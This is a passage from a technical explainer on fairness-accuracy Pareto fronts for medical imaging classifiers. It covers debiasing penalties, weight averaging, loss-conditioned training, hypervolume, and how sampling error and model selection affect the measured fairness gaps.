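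A group classifier can also fail because it is weak, even when the features still contain information about the group. To measure how much remains, Yang and colleagues freeze the features after training and fit a new classifier to predict the group from them.

### Penalties that match scores across groups

Instead of cleaning up the features, a penalty method adds a term to the loss that grows when the scores of different groups drift apart. A simple version appears in *Loss-Conditioned Utility-Fairness Boundary Modeling for Medical Imaging*, a 2026 study of glaucoma detection. For two groups and two labels, the complete loss in the usual notation is

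L = L_task + λ · L_fair, with L_fair = ¼ · Σ over a and y of |μ_{a,y} − μ_y|.

Here, L_task is the ordinary cross-entropy, μ_{a,y} is the average score of patients in group a whose true label is y, and μ_y is the average score of all patients with that label. MeanMatch, one of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested, penalises the same kind of difference.

Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men. If sick women score 0.5 on average and sick men 0.7, both averages are 0.1 away from the joint average of 0.6. If healthy women average 0.2 and healthy men 0.3, both are 0.05 away from their joint average of 0.25. L_fair is then (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05)/4 = 0.075.

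The penalty uses average scores because error rates have no useful gradient for training. Raising one patient's score from 0.61 to 0.62 changes the average slightly but doesn't change the decision at a threshold of 0.5. But groups with equal averages can still have unequal error rates. If two sick women both score 0.6 and two sick men score 0.3 and 0.9, both averages are 0.6, yet the model misses one of the men and neither of the women. MMDMatch addresses this by penalising the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between whole distributions, so it also penalises differences in the spread of scores.

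Both penalties fall to zero if the model gives everybody the same score. Only the task loss discourages this useless solution, so a large λ can easily produce levelling down. A batch may also contain too few sick patients from a small group to estimate a mean. In a batch of 64 images, for example, a group that makes up 5% of the patients and has a prevalence of 20% contributes fewer than one sick patient on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore oversample small groups so that every batch contains equal numbers from each group.

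*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer penalty with two terms that push the scores of sick and healthy patients apart. Both terms penalize the useless solution of scoring everybody alike. For the first term, the method searches each batch across age, race and sex for the group whose sick patients have the lowest average score. The term applies when that group's lowest-scoring sick patients do not score clearly above the highest-scoring healthy patients of any group. The second term does the reverse for the group whose healthy patients have the highest average score.

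Kurian and colleagues trained each method six times on 3,300 retinal images for glaucoma detection. Their disparity measure is zero when all groups have the same error rates, and they averaged it over age, race and sex. It fell from 0.354 with ordinary training to 0.226 with their penalty, while the AUROC fell by 0.006 from 0.845. GroupDRO reduced the disparity to 0.323 and lowered the AUROC by 0.011, and adversarial training reduced the disparity to 0.290 and lowered the AUROC by 0.008. Since they report one setting per method, each method would be a single point on a Pareto plot, and a different λ might have moved the adversarial model's point a long way.

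### Weight averaging

Weight averaging ignores groups altogether. In the moving-average version (MA), the program keeps a second copy of the network and nudges it towards the current weights after every training step:

copy ← 0.999 · copy + 0.001 · current weights.

The 0.999 is a typical value. The copy becomes the final model. Stochastic weight averaging densely (SWAD) takes a plain average of the weights from every step between a start and an end point, and uses the validation loss to choose both.

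Zong and colleagues explain SWAD in terms of flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Models from these regions tend to perform better on unfamiliar images. This could help a group that is rare in the training data, but the method isn't designed to narrow the gap between groups. Zong and colleagues suggest that its generality may be an advantage, because real datasets mix several causes of bias and most other methods target just one. SWAD is also a useful comparison on a Pareto plot, because if it does as well as an adversarial method, that method's improvement may have nothing to do with removing group information.

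### Grids and sweeps

One way to fill a plot is to train a grid of models that combines several methods, hyperparameter settings and random seeds. Hyperparameters are choices the developer makes before training, such as the learning rate, and the seed fixes the random starting point. Yang and colleagues trained a grid of 3,456 models, or 216 for each combination of task and patient attribute. A grid lets readers compare methods, but chance determines which parts of the front it covers. For example, a random search might produce 50 models with a gap of around 15 points and none with a gap of 5.

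In a sweep, the developer varies the trade-off deliberately, taking one method with the loss L = L_task + λ · L_fair and training a new model for each of several values of λ. A larger λ gives more weight to equality relative to accuracy, so the models should spread out along the front.

Zhang and colleagues had to use a different range of λ for each method because the penalties are on different scales. A λ of 1 might barely affect one method and overwhelm another, so it makes more sense to compare models with similar gaps than models with the same λ. They also balanced the groups in all of these runs, so their sweeps start from Balanced ERM at λ = 0, and a plot of them would need separate ERM models to show what ordinary training can do. The plot should also include the whole sweep. When Zhang and colleagues first kept only the setting with the best worst-group AUROC, they were left with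 weak penalties, and the methods seemed not to close the gaps in error rates.

### Why a weighted sum can miss part of the front

Even an endless sweep can skip good models. Suppose that only three models are possible, with these losses:

| Model | L_task | L_fair | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
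| C | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

None of them dominates another, so all three are on the front. But A has a lower total than B whenever λ is below 1.5, and C has a lower total than B whenever λ is above 0.67. Together these ranges cover every λ, so B never has the lowest total and the sweep skips it. A finer grid of λ values would only produce more copies of A and C.

On a plot of the two losses, B lies above the straight line from A to C, in a dent (a non-convex stretch) in the front. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and minimising the total means sliding that line down to the last model it can touch. That model is always A or C, so no choice of weights selects B.

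Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample for two data points, with the loss on each point in place of L_task and L_fair. The best compromise has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimizing any weighted sum gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. They also prove that some choice of weights recovers the best compromise if the losses are convex functions of the model's parameters, which is generally not the case for neural networks.

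The remedy is to limit L_fair. Minimising L_task subject to L_fair ≤ 0.15 rules out A and selects B, which has a lower task loss than C. FairALM, another method in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, enforces fairness with this kind of constraint.

It is hard to tell from a Pareto plot whether a sweep has missed part of the front. The plot shows AUROC and a gap in error rates, but training minimises two losses that only approximate them, so a dent in the front for the losses may not appear in the plot, and vice versa. Chance differences between training runs may also put a few models inside a dent.

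### One network for every value of λ

Taufiq and colleagues note that a sweep can require training hundreds or even thousands of models to approximate the front well. They instead train a single network that takes λ as an extra input, building on an earlier technique called You Only Train Once (YOTO). During training, the program repeatedly draws new values of λ, and the network learns to minimise the matching loss for each. The user can then enter any λ and get the corresponding classifier without further training.

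The network receives λ through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) layers. A small side network converts λ into a scale γ and a shift β for each channel of the main network, and the layer replaces each activation T with γ · T + β. According to the theory, a large enough network can match separately trained models at every λ. Taufiq and colleagues admit that it is hard to check whether a network is large enough, but their curves for tabular data, face photographs and text agreed with those from separate models. Because the network still minimises weighted sums, it can't reliably reach points inside a dent. Its output may change smoothly as λ moves from A's range to C's, but the loss doesn't ensure that the models in between are good.

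*Loss-Conditioned Utility-Fairness Boundary Modeling for Medical Imaging* tests the idea on Harvard-GF-3300, the glaucoma images that Kurian and colleagues also used, with women and men as the groups. The researchers used the penalty on average scores described above, but with weights that add up to one:

L = (1 − λ) · L_task + λ · L_fair, for λ = 0, 1/8, 2/8, …, 1.

These nine settings run from pure accuracy to pure fairness. The team trained a separate model for each setting on each of four backbones (the main network architectures), 36 in all. They then trained one conditioned network per backbone and evaluated it at the same nine settings, and at up to 121 settings, some of which it had not seen in training. Every run lasted 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, so for each backbone the conditioned network trained for 20 epochs and the nine separate models for a total of 180.

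The fronts plot accuracy against the equalised odds difference on the test images. The table gives each front's hypervolume (roughly, how much of the plot the front dominates, so higher is better), with its number of models in brackets.

| Backbone | Nine separate models | One conditioned network, 9 settings | One conditioned network, 121 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 (4) | 0.74 (5) | 0.74 (11) |
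| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.77 (5) | 0.76 (4) | 0.77 (11) |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.77 (5) | 0.74 (6) | 0.75 (7) |
| ViT-Small | 0.77 (3) | 0.77 (4) | 0.78 (14) |

The conditioned networks came within 0.03 of the separate models with a ninth of the training. Going from 9 to 121 settings put more models on the front but raised the hypervolume by at most 0.01, so the extra settings mainly filled gaps between existing points. The study gives no uncertainty intervals for these figures, and differences of 0.01 are too small to rank the backbones.

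The extra input alone might have spread out the points. To check this, the researchers retrained the conditioned DenseNet-121 with a second copy of the cross-entropy in place of the fairness loss. Because the two weights add up to one, the total loss was then the same at every setting. These models clustered in a small area of the plot, while the network trained with the fairness loss reached much smaller gaps. This is good evidence that the fairness loss caused the spread, though only for one backbone.

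The study's fronts plot accuracy, which makes them hard to compare with fronts that plot AUROC. The researchers counted every score of 0.5 or more as positive, at all settings. Suppose a strong fairness penalty moves all the scores to between 0.51 and 0.55 without changing their order. The model then classifies every image as positive, so accuracy drops to 52%, the share of images with glaucoma, and the equalised odds difference drops to zero, while the AUROC stays the same. The fixed threshold may therefore cause some of the accuracy loss along these fronts, and a plot with AUROC could look flatter.

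The smallest gaps also need caution. The researchers highlight a conditioned ViT-Small that caught 83.33% of glaucoma cases in one group and 82.67% in the other, with a specificity of 66.67% in both. The difference in cases caught is one patient among 150 with glaucoma. With 121 settings and one test set, a few gaps will be this small by luck.

### Giving every method the same chance

A Pareto plot can only compare methods if they all had the same opportunity to do well. Most obviously, each method needs the same number of training runs. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the AUROC varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 12 runs will be about 0.016 above average, so a method with 12 runs will seem better by that much than a method with one. Yang and colleagues gave each method 12 randomly chosen settings and three seeds per setting. Zong and colleagues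 gave each method 20 runs for every combination of dataset and patient attribute.

Equal budgets per method still leave ERM at a disadvantage if all the other methods are combined into one front. Yang and colleagues' plots contain 36 ERM models and 180 others, so the others have five times as many chances to produce a point that looks good by luck. It would be fairer to compare ERM's front with each other method's front separately, or to train as many ERM models as there are models from all the other methods combined.

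The choice of settings to tune matters as much as the number of runs. Zong and colleagues varied only the learning rate for ERM, but for GroupDRO they also varied the group adjustment and the weight decay, which is the penalty on large weights. They therefore searched ERM's learning rate more thoroughly, but never tried ERM with stronger regularisation. Yang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every method, along with each method's own settings. This design is better because ERM can then also benefit from ordinary regularisation.

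Training every method with the same fixed setting is no substitute for tuning, because that setting may favour whichever method it suits. Kurian and colleagues trained all their models with a learning rate of 0.001. Zong and colleagues, using other datasets and a different network, found that nearly every method did best at around 0.0001, though one needed a much higher rate.

The backbone and its pretraining should also be the same, or the plot will partly compare architectures. Yang and colleagues used DenseNet-121 throughout, while Zong and colleagues used ResNet-18, with a three-dimensional version for volumetric scans. Both teams initialized their two-dimensional networks with weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

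The rule for ending training also needs to match across methods. Both teams stopped a run when the worst-group AUROC on validation images had failed to improve for five checks in a row, and they applied this rule to ERM too. In Sagawa and colleagues' hair-colour results, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 25.0% after a short fixed training time, 41.1% after training to the end, and 47.8% when the researchers searched over regularisation and stopping times and kept the model with the best worst-group validation accuracy. GroupDRO reached 88.9% in the same search, well above even the strongest ERM baseline. But a debiasing method that scored 45% would have beaten the weakest baseline by 20 points while still falling short of the strongest.

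Even a small addition to training can confound a comparison if only some of the models receive it. The glaucoma study applied weight averaging to the conditioned ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 but not to the separately trained models. The two conditioned networks still had lower hypervolumes than their separately trained counterparts, so the averaging did not create a false win. If their hypervolumes had been higher, it would have been unclear whether the conditioning or the averaging was responsible.

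## Drawing the front and measuring its uncertainty

Once every network has an overall AUROC and a gap, finding the Pareto front takes one sort and one pass through the list:

1. Sort the models by AUROC, from high to low. If two models tie, put the one with the smaller gap first.
2. Keep the first model.
3. Go down the list and keep each model whose gap is smaller than every gap kept so far.

This works because every model higher up the list has at least as high an AUROC, so a model further down can only earn its place with a smaller gap. Here is the procedure on eight invented models, with the gap in FNR as the fairness axis:

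| Model | AUROC | FNR gap | Smallest gap kept so far | On the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM-1 | 0.840 | 0.20 | – | yes |
| Resampling | 0.838 | 0.16 | 0.20 | yes |
| ERM-2 | 0.836 | 0.14 | 0.16 | yes |
| GroupDRO | 0.834 | 0.08 | 0.14 | yes |
| ERM-3 | 0.832 | 0.18 | 0.08 | no |
| DANN-1 | 0.828 | 0.03 | 0.08 | yes |
| DANN-2 | 0.815 | 0.05 | 0.03 | no |
| CDANN | 0.800 | 0.02 | 0.03 | yes |

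Six models remain on the front. The line through them should be a staircase, because a straight line between two points suggests intermediate models that nobody has trained. Leaving the other two models on the plot in a paler colour helps show how much the results of a single method vary.

The trade-off between AUROC and the fairness gap changes a great deal along this front. Going from ERM-1 to DANN-1 narrows the gap by 17 points and lowers AUROC by 0.012, or about 1.4 points for each thousandth of AUROC lost. Going on to CDANN narrows the gap by only 1 more point and lowers AUROC by another 0.028, so this step loses about 40 times as much AUROC per point. The average over the whole front, 18 points for 0.040, is therefore a poor summary of either step.

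### Hypervolume

Comparing two fronts is harder than comparing two models, because the fronts may cross. Researchers often reduce each front to its hypervolume, which is an area when the plot has two axes. To compute it, they choose a reference point that is worse than the models on both axes. Each model covers the rectangle between itself and the reference point, and the hypervolume is the total area covered, counting overlaps once.

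With a reference point at an AUROC of 0.75 and a gap of 0.25, the area in the example splits into vertical slices, each with a height of 0.25 minus the smallest gap available at its AUROC.

| AUROC range | Smallest gap | Width × height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 to 0.800 | 0.02 | 0.050 × 0.23 | 0.01150 |
| 0.800 to 0.828 | 0.03 | 0.028 × 0.22 | 0.00616 |
| 0.828 to 0.834 | 0.08 | 0.006 × 0.17 | 0.00102 |
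| 0.834 to 0.836 | 0.14 | 0.002 × 0.11 | 0.00022 |
| 0.836 to 0.838 | 0.16 | 0.002 × 0.09 | 0.00018 |
| 0.838 to 0.840 | 0.20 | 0.002 × 0.05 | 0.00010 |
| Total | | | 0.01918 |

Hypervolume is popular partly because a front that is better than another everywhere has a larger hypervolume. According to *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013), no other common indicator guarantees this strictly. But when fronts cross, their ranking depends on the reference point. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that hypervolumes can be highly sensitive to this point, and that a solution beyond it adds nothing to the hypervolume. That paper uses a common rule, which takes the worst value on the front for each axis and moves a tenth of the front's range further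 out. For the eight models, this puts the reference point at an AUROC of 0.796 and a gap of 0.218.

The next table compares the three ERM models with the single CDANN model under that rule and three other choices.

| Reference point (AUROC, gap) | ERM | CDANN |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 (worst conceivable values) | 0.722 | 0.784 |
| 0.5, 1 (random ranking) | 0.292 | 0.294 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.0097 | 0.0115 |
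| 0.796, 0.218 (one tenth beyond the front) | 0.0032 | 0.0008 |

CDANN ranks higher three times and then falls behind by a factor of four, although only the reference point has changed. With a distant reference point, a small gap adds a lot of hypervolume, because it counts over a wide range of AUROCs that no sensible developer would accept. Even with the reference point at 0.75 and 0.25, adding CDANN to the other models raises the hypervolume by 0.0005, while adding GroupDRO raises it by less than 0.0004. Yet GroupDRO narrows the gap by 6 points while lowering AUROC by 0.002, and no other model on the front narrows it as much per unit of AUROC lost.

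One defence is to set the reference point, before seeing the results, at the lowest AUROC and the largest gap that a hospital would tolerate. Another is to report several reference points and call it a tie if the winner changes between them.

Changing the units of an axis does not affect how fronts rank by hypervolume, as long as the reference point is converted too. For example, writing gaps in percentage points instead of fractions multiplies every hypervolume by 100. The ranking can change when software rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1 and puts the reference point in the corner, because the reference point then depends on the range used for rescaling. A nonlinear scale, such as the logarithm of the gap, can also change the ranking, because it enlarges differences between small gaps.

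### Spread, evenness and count

Two fronts with the same hypervolume can offer a hospital different choices, for example two models or twenty. Özbulak and colleagues therefore add indicators from engineering optimisation:

- Spread measures how much of each axis the front covers. The overall version multiplies the coverage of the axes. On scales from 0 to 1, the example gives 0.04 × 0.18 = 0.0072. Because one narrow axis drags the product down so far, they prefer the average, here 0.11.
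- Evenness is 1/(1 + D). For each model on the front, count the other front models within a chosen distance; D is the standard deviation of these counts. If all models have equally many neighbours, the score is 1.
- Count is the number of models on the front, six in the example, which they divide by the highest count among the systems under comparison. They also report the share of all models that are on the front, here 6/8 or 0.75.

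Evenness depends on the units. On the raw scales, DANN-1 and CDANN are 0.030 apart, and ERM-1 and the resampled model are 0.040 apart. Rescaling each axis so that the front runs from 0 to 1 changes those distances to 0.70 and 0.23, so the pair that was closer together is now about three times as far apart as the other pair.

Özbulak and colleagues plot the five indicators (hypervolume, average spread, evenness and both counts) on the spokes of a radar chart and summarize them by the enclosed area, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They compared two systems on each of three medical datasets. On the first two, the systems were a DenseNet and a small vision transformer, both trained with a fairness penalty. On the third, both systems were networks that generate 25 classifiers for different weightings of accuracy and fairness, a method related to loss-conditioned training. One network was designed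 for equality between the sexes and the other for equality between racial groups.

| Dataset and task | Systems | Hypervolume | Radar area |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBRSET, diabetic eye disease | DenseNet, transformer | 0.64, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.44 |
| Shenzhen, tuberculosis on X-rays | DenseNet, transformer | 0.86, 0.79 | 0.29, 0.26 |
| Harvard, glaucoma | sex, race | 0.76, 0.73 | 0.28, 0.35 |

The performance axis was the F1 score for mBRSET and Shenzhen and accuracy for glaucoma, so these figures can't be compared with a hypervolume based on AUROC. The fairness axes showed equalised odds differences by obesity for mBRSET, by sex for Shenzhen, and by both sex and race for glaucoma.

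The transformer won on one dataset and the DenseNet on another by both summaries. On the glaucoma images, the two summaries give different winners. Özbulak and colleagues follow the radar area and prefer the system trained for racial equality, because it had more models on its front and they were more evenly spaced. That choice seems doubtful, because they describe the counts as auxiliary, for use when other indicators cannot separate two systems, and call hypervolume the more reliable measure. They also list the equal weighting of the indicators as a limitation. In one of their simulations, a system with a single front model and a hypervolume of 0.24 lost to a system with eight front models and a hypervolume of 0.09.

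At the fair end of the glaucoma fronts, both systems have a classifier with no gap, an accuracy of 0.54 and an F1 score of 0.70. A classifier that labels every image as glaucoma has exactly these values when 54% of the patients have the disease, so this model is probably useless. With the reference point at the worst possible values, it would have a hypervolume of 0.54 by itself, which is most of the 0.76 that the better system achieved.

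Near-identical models also inflate the counts. Özbulak and colleagues merge models whose results differ by less than a millionth. But in a test set with 200 sick patients per group, reclassifying one patient changes the FNR gap by 0.005, so this tolerance removes little besides exact duplicates.

### Sampling error in the gap

So far the example has treated each gap as exact. Each one is really an estimate from the sick patients who happened to be in the test set, and its standard error is

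SE = √( FNR_A · (1 − FNR_A) / n_A + FNR_B · (1 − FNR_B) / n_B ),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of sick patients in the two groups. With 200 in each group and an FNR of 20%, this is √(0.16/200 + 0.16/200) = 0.04, or 4 points. To bring it down to 1 point, a researcher would need 3,200 sick patients per group. If 10% of patients have the disease, that means 32,000 patients in each.

With a standard error of 4 points, a model with no true gap shows an absolute gap of about 3 points on average (0.04 · √(2/π) = 0.032). The gaps of DANN-1 and CDANN, 3 and 2 points, are therefore no larger than chance would produce. They don't establish equality either, because an approximate 95% interval for DANN-1 runs from 5 points in one direction to 11 in the other. The last step on the front, from DANN-1 to CDANN, loses considerable accuracy to narrow the gap by 1 point, the equivalent of two patients.

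Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this upward bias affects the usual summaries of differences between groups, and that it is worst when some groups are small. Bootstrapping, the obvious remedy, makes the bias worse. A bootstrap draws patients from the test set at random, with replacement, and recalculates the gap many times to see how much it varies. Each redraw adds sampling noise to the noise already in the test set. If the true gap is zero and the test set shows 3 points, the bootstrap gaps will average about 4. Lum and colleagues derive a measure that corrects for both sources of noise and uses the variance of performance across groups instead of the largest difference. On a standard income dataset, the uncorrected measures indicated significant disparities, but the corrected one did not.

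With only two groups, a simpler solution is to bootstrap the signed difference, for example by always subtracting the men's FNR from the women's. The interval can then include zero. The absolute value is needed only for placing the point on the plot.

With more than two groups, Lotfinia and colleagues estimate the gap that chance alone would produce. For each bootstrap sample, they subtract each group's result on the full test set from its result in the sample, which removes any true difference between groups. They then subtract the smallest remainder from the largest. The average over 1,000 samples is the chance gap. A plot could show it as a horizontal line and warn that differences between models below the line mean little.

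They also draw whole patients, each with all of their images. Repeated X-rays of one person tend to produce the same error, so they carry less information than X-rays of different people. To measure this effect, Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the recorded race among patients, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. Tests at the 5% level should then flag about 5% of comparisons. For the FPR, tests that resampled patients flagged 5.2%, while tests that treated images as independent flagged 52%.

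Very small groups need other methods, because the bootstrap can only resample the observed patients. If a group has five sick patients and the model catches all of them, every bootstrap sample will show an FNR of zero, and the interval will have no width. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes bootstrap intervals as unreliable for extremely small samples. For error rates, *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), uses the Wilson interval, which runs from 0 to 43% for these five patients. For the AUROC of groups with 50 patients or fewer, it replaces the standard interval with one that is more reliable in small samples.

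A permutation test is another way to check a single model's gap. The basic version, described in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), shuffles the group labels, recalculates the gap, repeats this 100,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. Sutariya and Petersen first divide each gap by its standard error, so that the test also works for measures such as the AUROC.

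### Why the best points look too good

A front consists of the most extreme results in a collection, and extreme results are partly due to luck. Suppose a researcher trains 50 models that all have the same AUROC and a true gap of 8 points. The standard error of each measured gap is again 4 points, but the models are all tested on the same patients, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.75, the smallest of the 50 measured gaps will be about 4 points on average. The front would show half the true gap, and training another 50 equally good models would make it look even better.

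Taking the absolute value of the gap tends to make a true gap near zero look too large when the model was chosen in advance. Picking the best of many models has the opposite effect, and tends to make the gap look too small. The plot doesn't show which effect is stronger.

The standard remedy is to choose the models on validation data and measure them again on test data that played no part in the choice. It matters that the decision thresholds also come from the validation data. Say the eight models above were measured on validation images. The six that survived then go to the test set:

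| Model | Validation AUROC, gap | Test AUROC, gap |
|---|---|---|
| ERM-1 | 0.840, 0.20 | 0.835, 0.17 |
| Resampling | 0.838, 0.16 | 0.836, 0.19 |
| ERM-2 | 0.836, 0.14 | 0.833, 0.12 |
| GroupDRO | 0.834, 0.08 | 0.829, 0.10 |
| DANN-1 | 0.828, 0.03 | 0.824, 0.06 |
| CDANN | 0.800, 0.02 | 0.797, 0.07 |

The models with the smallest validation gaps got worse, as expected after selecting for small gaps. ERM-1 and the resampled model swapped places, and DANN-1 now dominates CDANN.

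Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, give two reasons not to rerun the front algorithm on the test results and drop CDANN. A user who had only the validation results might have picked CDANN, so leaving it out overstates the performance that user would get. Rerunning the algorithm would also favour methods that produce as many models as possible, because the best ones would be selected using the test set.

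They propose drawing two fronts through the chosen models. The optimistic front leaves out every model that another chosen model dominates on the test data. The pessimistic front leaves out every model that dominates another chosen model on the same data. In the example, the optimistic front contains every model except CDANN and has a hypervolume of 0.0155 (with the reference point at 0.75 and 0.25). The pessimistic front contains every model except DANN-1 and has a hypervolume of 0.0140. Both hypervolumes are well below the 0.0192 measured on the validation data.

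Feurer and colleagues tried this on a credit dataset, with precision and recall as the axes and random forests as the models. When they increased the settings tried from 200 to 500, the validation hypervolume rose from 0.643 to 0.656. The optimistic test value also rose, from 0.627 to 0.638, but the pessimistic one fell from 0.606 to 0.572, because the longer search had added models that did well on the validation data but poorly on the test data. Feurer and colleagues count one method as better on hypervolume only if its pessimistic value exceeds the other's optimistic value. By this rule, random forests were better than linear models at 200 settings but not at 500.

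Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, make the same separation with tables of census data instead of images. For each dataset, they trained 1,000 models on 60% of the data, chose a model on another 20%, and drew its front on the last 20% with bootstrap intervals. Medical imaging papers are less consistent. Özbulak and colleagues chose models on validation data and measured them on test data in only one of their three comparisons, the one on mBRSET. They used the test set for both steps in their glaucoma fronts and the validation set for both in their tuberculosis fronts.

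### Paired comparisons and repeated training

Intervals around single points don't reliably show whether two models differ. Sutariya and Petersen point out that two groups of patients are independent samples, whereas two models tested on the same patients form a paired comparison. An unusually difficult set of patients worsens both models' results, and subtracting one result from the other cancels this shared error.

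A paired bootstrap makes use of this:

1. Draw patients at random with replacement, each with all of their images.
2. Calculate the AUROC and the signed gap of every model on this same draw, with the thresholds fixed.
3. Record the differences between models, and which models are on the front.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.

The middle 95% of the differences between two models across draws gives an interval for the true difference. The share of draws in which a model is on the front shows how stable its place there is, but it isn't the probability that the model belongs on the true front.

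In the original example, the gaps for GroupDRO and ERM-2 differ by 6 points. If each model had been tested on a different set of patients, the standard error of that difference would be about 5.7 points. If both were tested on the same patients and disagreed on only 10% of the sick patients in each group, the standard error would fall to about 3.2 points. The difference would then be nearly twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not convincing.

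Pairing helps even more with the AUROC. With 400 sick and 3,600 healthy patients in total, an AUROC of 0.83 has a standard error of about 0.013 by the usual formula, which is larger than the 0.012 difference between ERM-1 and DANN-1. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is only 0.006. Two intervals can therefore overlap heavily on a plot even when the data are enough to tell the models apart.

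The bootstrap keeps the trained networks fixed, so it doesn't measure how results would vary with another random seed, which a claim about a method must take into account. Researchers should therefore train every setting with several seeds, choose settings by their average validation results, and report the test results of all seeds. Keeping only the best seed reintroduces the selection bias. More seeds don't make up for a small test set, however, because all of them are tested on the same patients. A bootstrap can cover both sources of error by drawing seeds as well as patients in each round, although with three seeds the estimate of variation between runs will be very rough.

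A hospital that has already chosen one trained network needs to know that network's error rates, and it can't get them from the results of networks trained with other seeds.

### Intervals for the achievable front

All of these methods describe trained networks. Taufiq and colleagues instead aim to estimate the achievable curve τ*(ψ), the smallest unfairness possible at a minimum accuracy ψ. They train one loss-conditioned network and use held-out calibration data to build a band that should contain the curve.

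The upper edge comes from two bounds on a single trained model h: a lower bound L on its accuracy and an upper bound U on its unfairness. Each bound fails with probability at most α/2, so both hold with probability at least 1 − α. When both hold, h has accuracy at least L and unfairness at most U. The lowest unfairness achievable with accuracy at least L therefore can't exceed U, so τ*(L) ≤ U.

The bound holds even if h is poorly trained, though it may then be loose. The same logic works for AUROC and the FNR gap, given valid bounds for them. For GroupDRO, with standard errors of 0.013 for AUROC and 4 points for the gap, the lower bound on AUROC is about 0.81 and the upper bound on the gap is about 16 points. We can then say with roughly 95% confidence that an AUROC of 0.81 is compatible with a gap of 16 points or less. This is a weak claim, since the model's observed gap is 8 points, and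 it also assumes that nobody used the calibration data to pick the model.

The lower edge is the harder part, because a model's own unfairness doesn't limit how well a better model could do. Taufiq and colleagues write

τ*(U_acc) ≥ L_fair − Δ(h),

where U_acc is an upper bound on the accuracy of h, L_fair is a lower bound on its unfairness, and Δ(h) is the amount by which its unfairness exceeds the best possible at the same accuracy. Nobody knows Δ(h). They estimate it by training a few separate models, two in their main experiments. If any of these beats the conditioned network, they lower the edge by the largest margin. They also prove that Δ(h) shrinks as the training data grow, but only for a model that truly minimises unfairness on the training data at the required accuracy, and under conditions on the kind of model and the smoothness of the curve.

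This correction changed only 2 of 12 curves across all experiments, but its effect can be large. On the income dataset, with equalised odds as the fairness measure, 54% of the separately trained models fell below the uncorrected lower edge, where in theory almost none should be. After the correction with two models, none did.

The bounds can come from several methods. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any sample size and makes few assumptions, but its bounds are wide. With 200 sick patients per group, it would put a margin of around 20 points on an FNR gap. The normal approximation would give about 8 points, but it is only accurate in large samples. Whichever method is used, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples and applies to one setting at a time, so it doesn't cover the whole curve simultaneously. It also assumes that the calibration patients represent the population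 of interest.

Taufiq and colleagues used the band to audit other methods on two tabular datasets, face photographs and online comments. About 45% of the models from adversarial training lay above the upper edge, compared with 2% of the models trained separately with the standard penalty. Chance variation in the calibration sample is unlikely to explain why those adversarial models lay above the band, and better trade-offs almost certainly exist. They did not audit models on medical images, where small groups have few calibration patients, so the band would often be wide.

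A model above the band's upper edge is probably worse than it needs to be. But the claim that the dataset's images don't permit a smaller gap at a given accuracy relies on the lower edge, which is trustworthy only if a few extra training runs came close to the best possible network.

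## What published fronts show about the cost of debiasing

Debiasing appears to reduce performance only slightly on the fronts that Yang and colleagues published in 2024, but substantially in Zhang and colleagues' 2022 study of the same chest X-rays. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things.

### Fronts for chest X-rays, eyes and skin

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks, covering every combination of four tasks, four patient attributes and six algorithms. The tasks were "no finding", enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and collapsed lung. The attributes were age, race, sex, and sex and race together (White men compared with Black women). The algorithms were ordinary training (ERM), resampling, GroupDRO, the adversarial methods DANN and CDANN, and a moving average of the weights.

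The best ERM models had gaps for all four attributes. The largest gaps, about 30 percentage points, were between age groups. For enlarged hearts, the ERM models' false negative rates differed by about 20 points between patients over 80 and patients aged 18 to 40. GroupDRO and DANN closed this gap while keeping overall AUROC similar. Resampling also narrowed gaps, but only in some settings.

Sampling error can't explain a 20-point gap. The test set had 8,063 images of the older group and 7,319 of the younger. Even if only 200 of the younger patients' images showed an enlarged heart, the standard error of the gap would be about 3.5 points, or somewhat more after accounting for patients with several images.

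Yang and colleagues describe the front as steep, meaning that a small loss of AUROC goes with a large reduction in the gap. In the preprint, they describe several algorithms as achieving fairness "without losing overall performance", which they changed to the more careful "without losing notable overall performance" in the published paper. Results were similar for the networks they trained on 14 labels at once. ERM had the best overall AUROC but a large gap, while DANN and CDANN had small gaps and a slightly lower AUROC.

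Debiasing may have reduced accuracy so little because the networks were relying on information about the patient's group that they didn't need for diagnosis. In Yang and colleagues' tests, networks whose internal features revealed more about the patient's group also had larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.81 for enlarged hearts and age, 0.71 for fluid around the lungs and race, and 0.59 for collapsed lung and sex. If a network uses signs of age as evidence of disease, removing them might shrink the gap without discarding much that helps with diagnosis. The correlations fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a network can encode age without using it, and a strong adversarial penalty may change the features and the gap through separate mechanisms.

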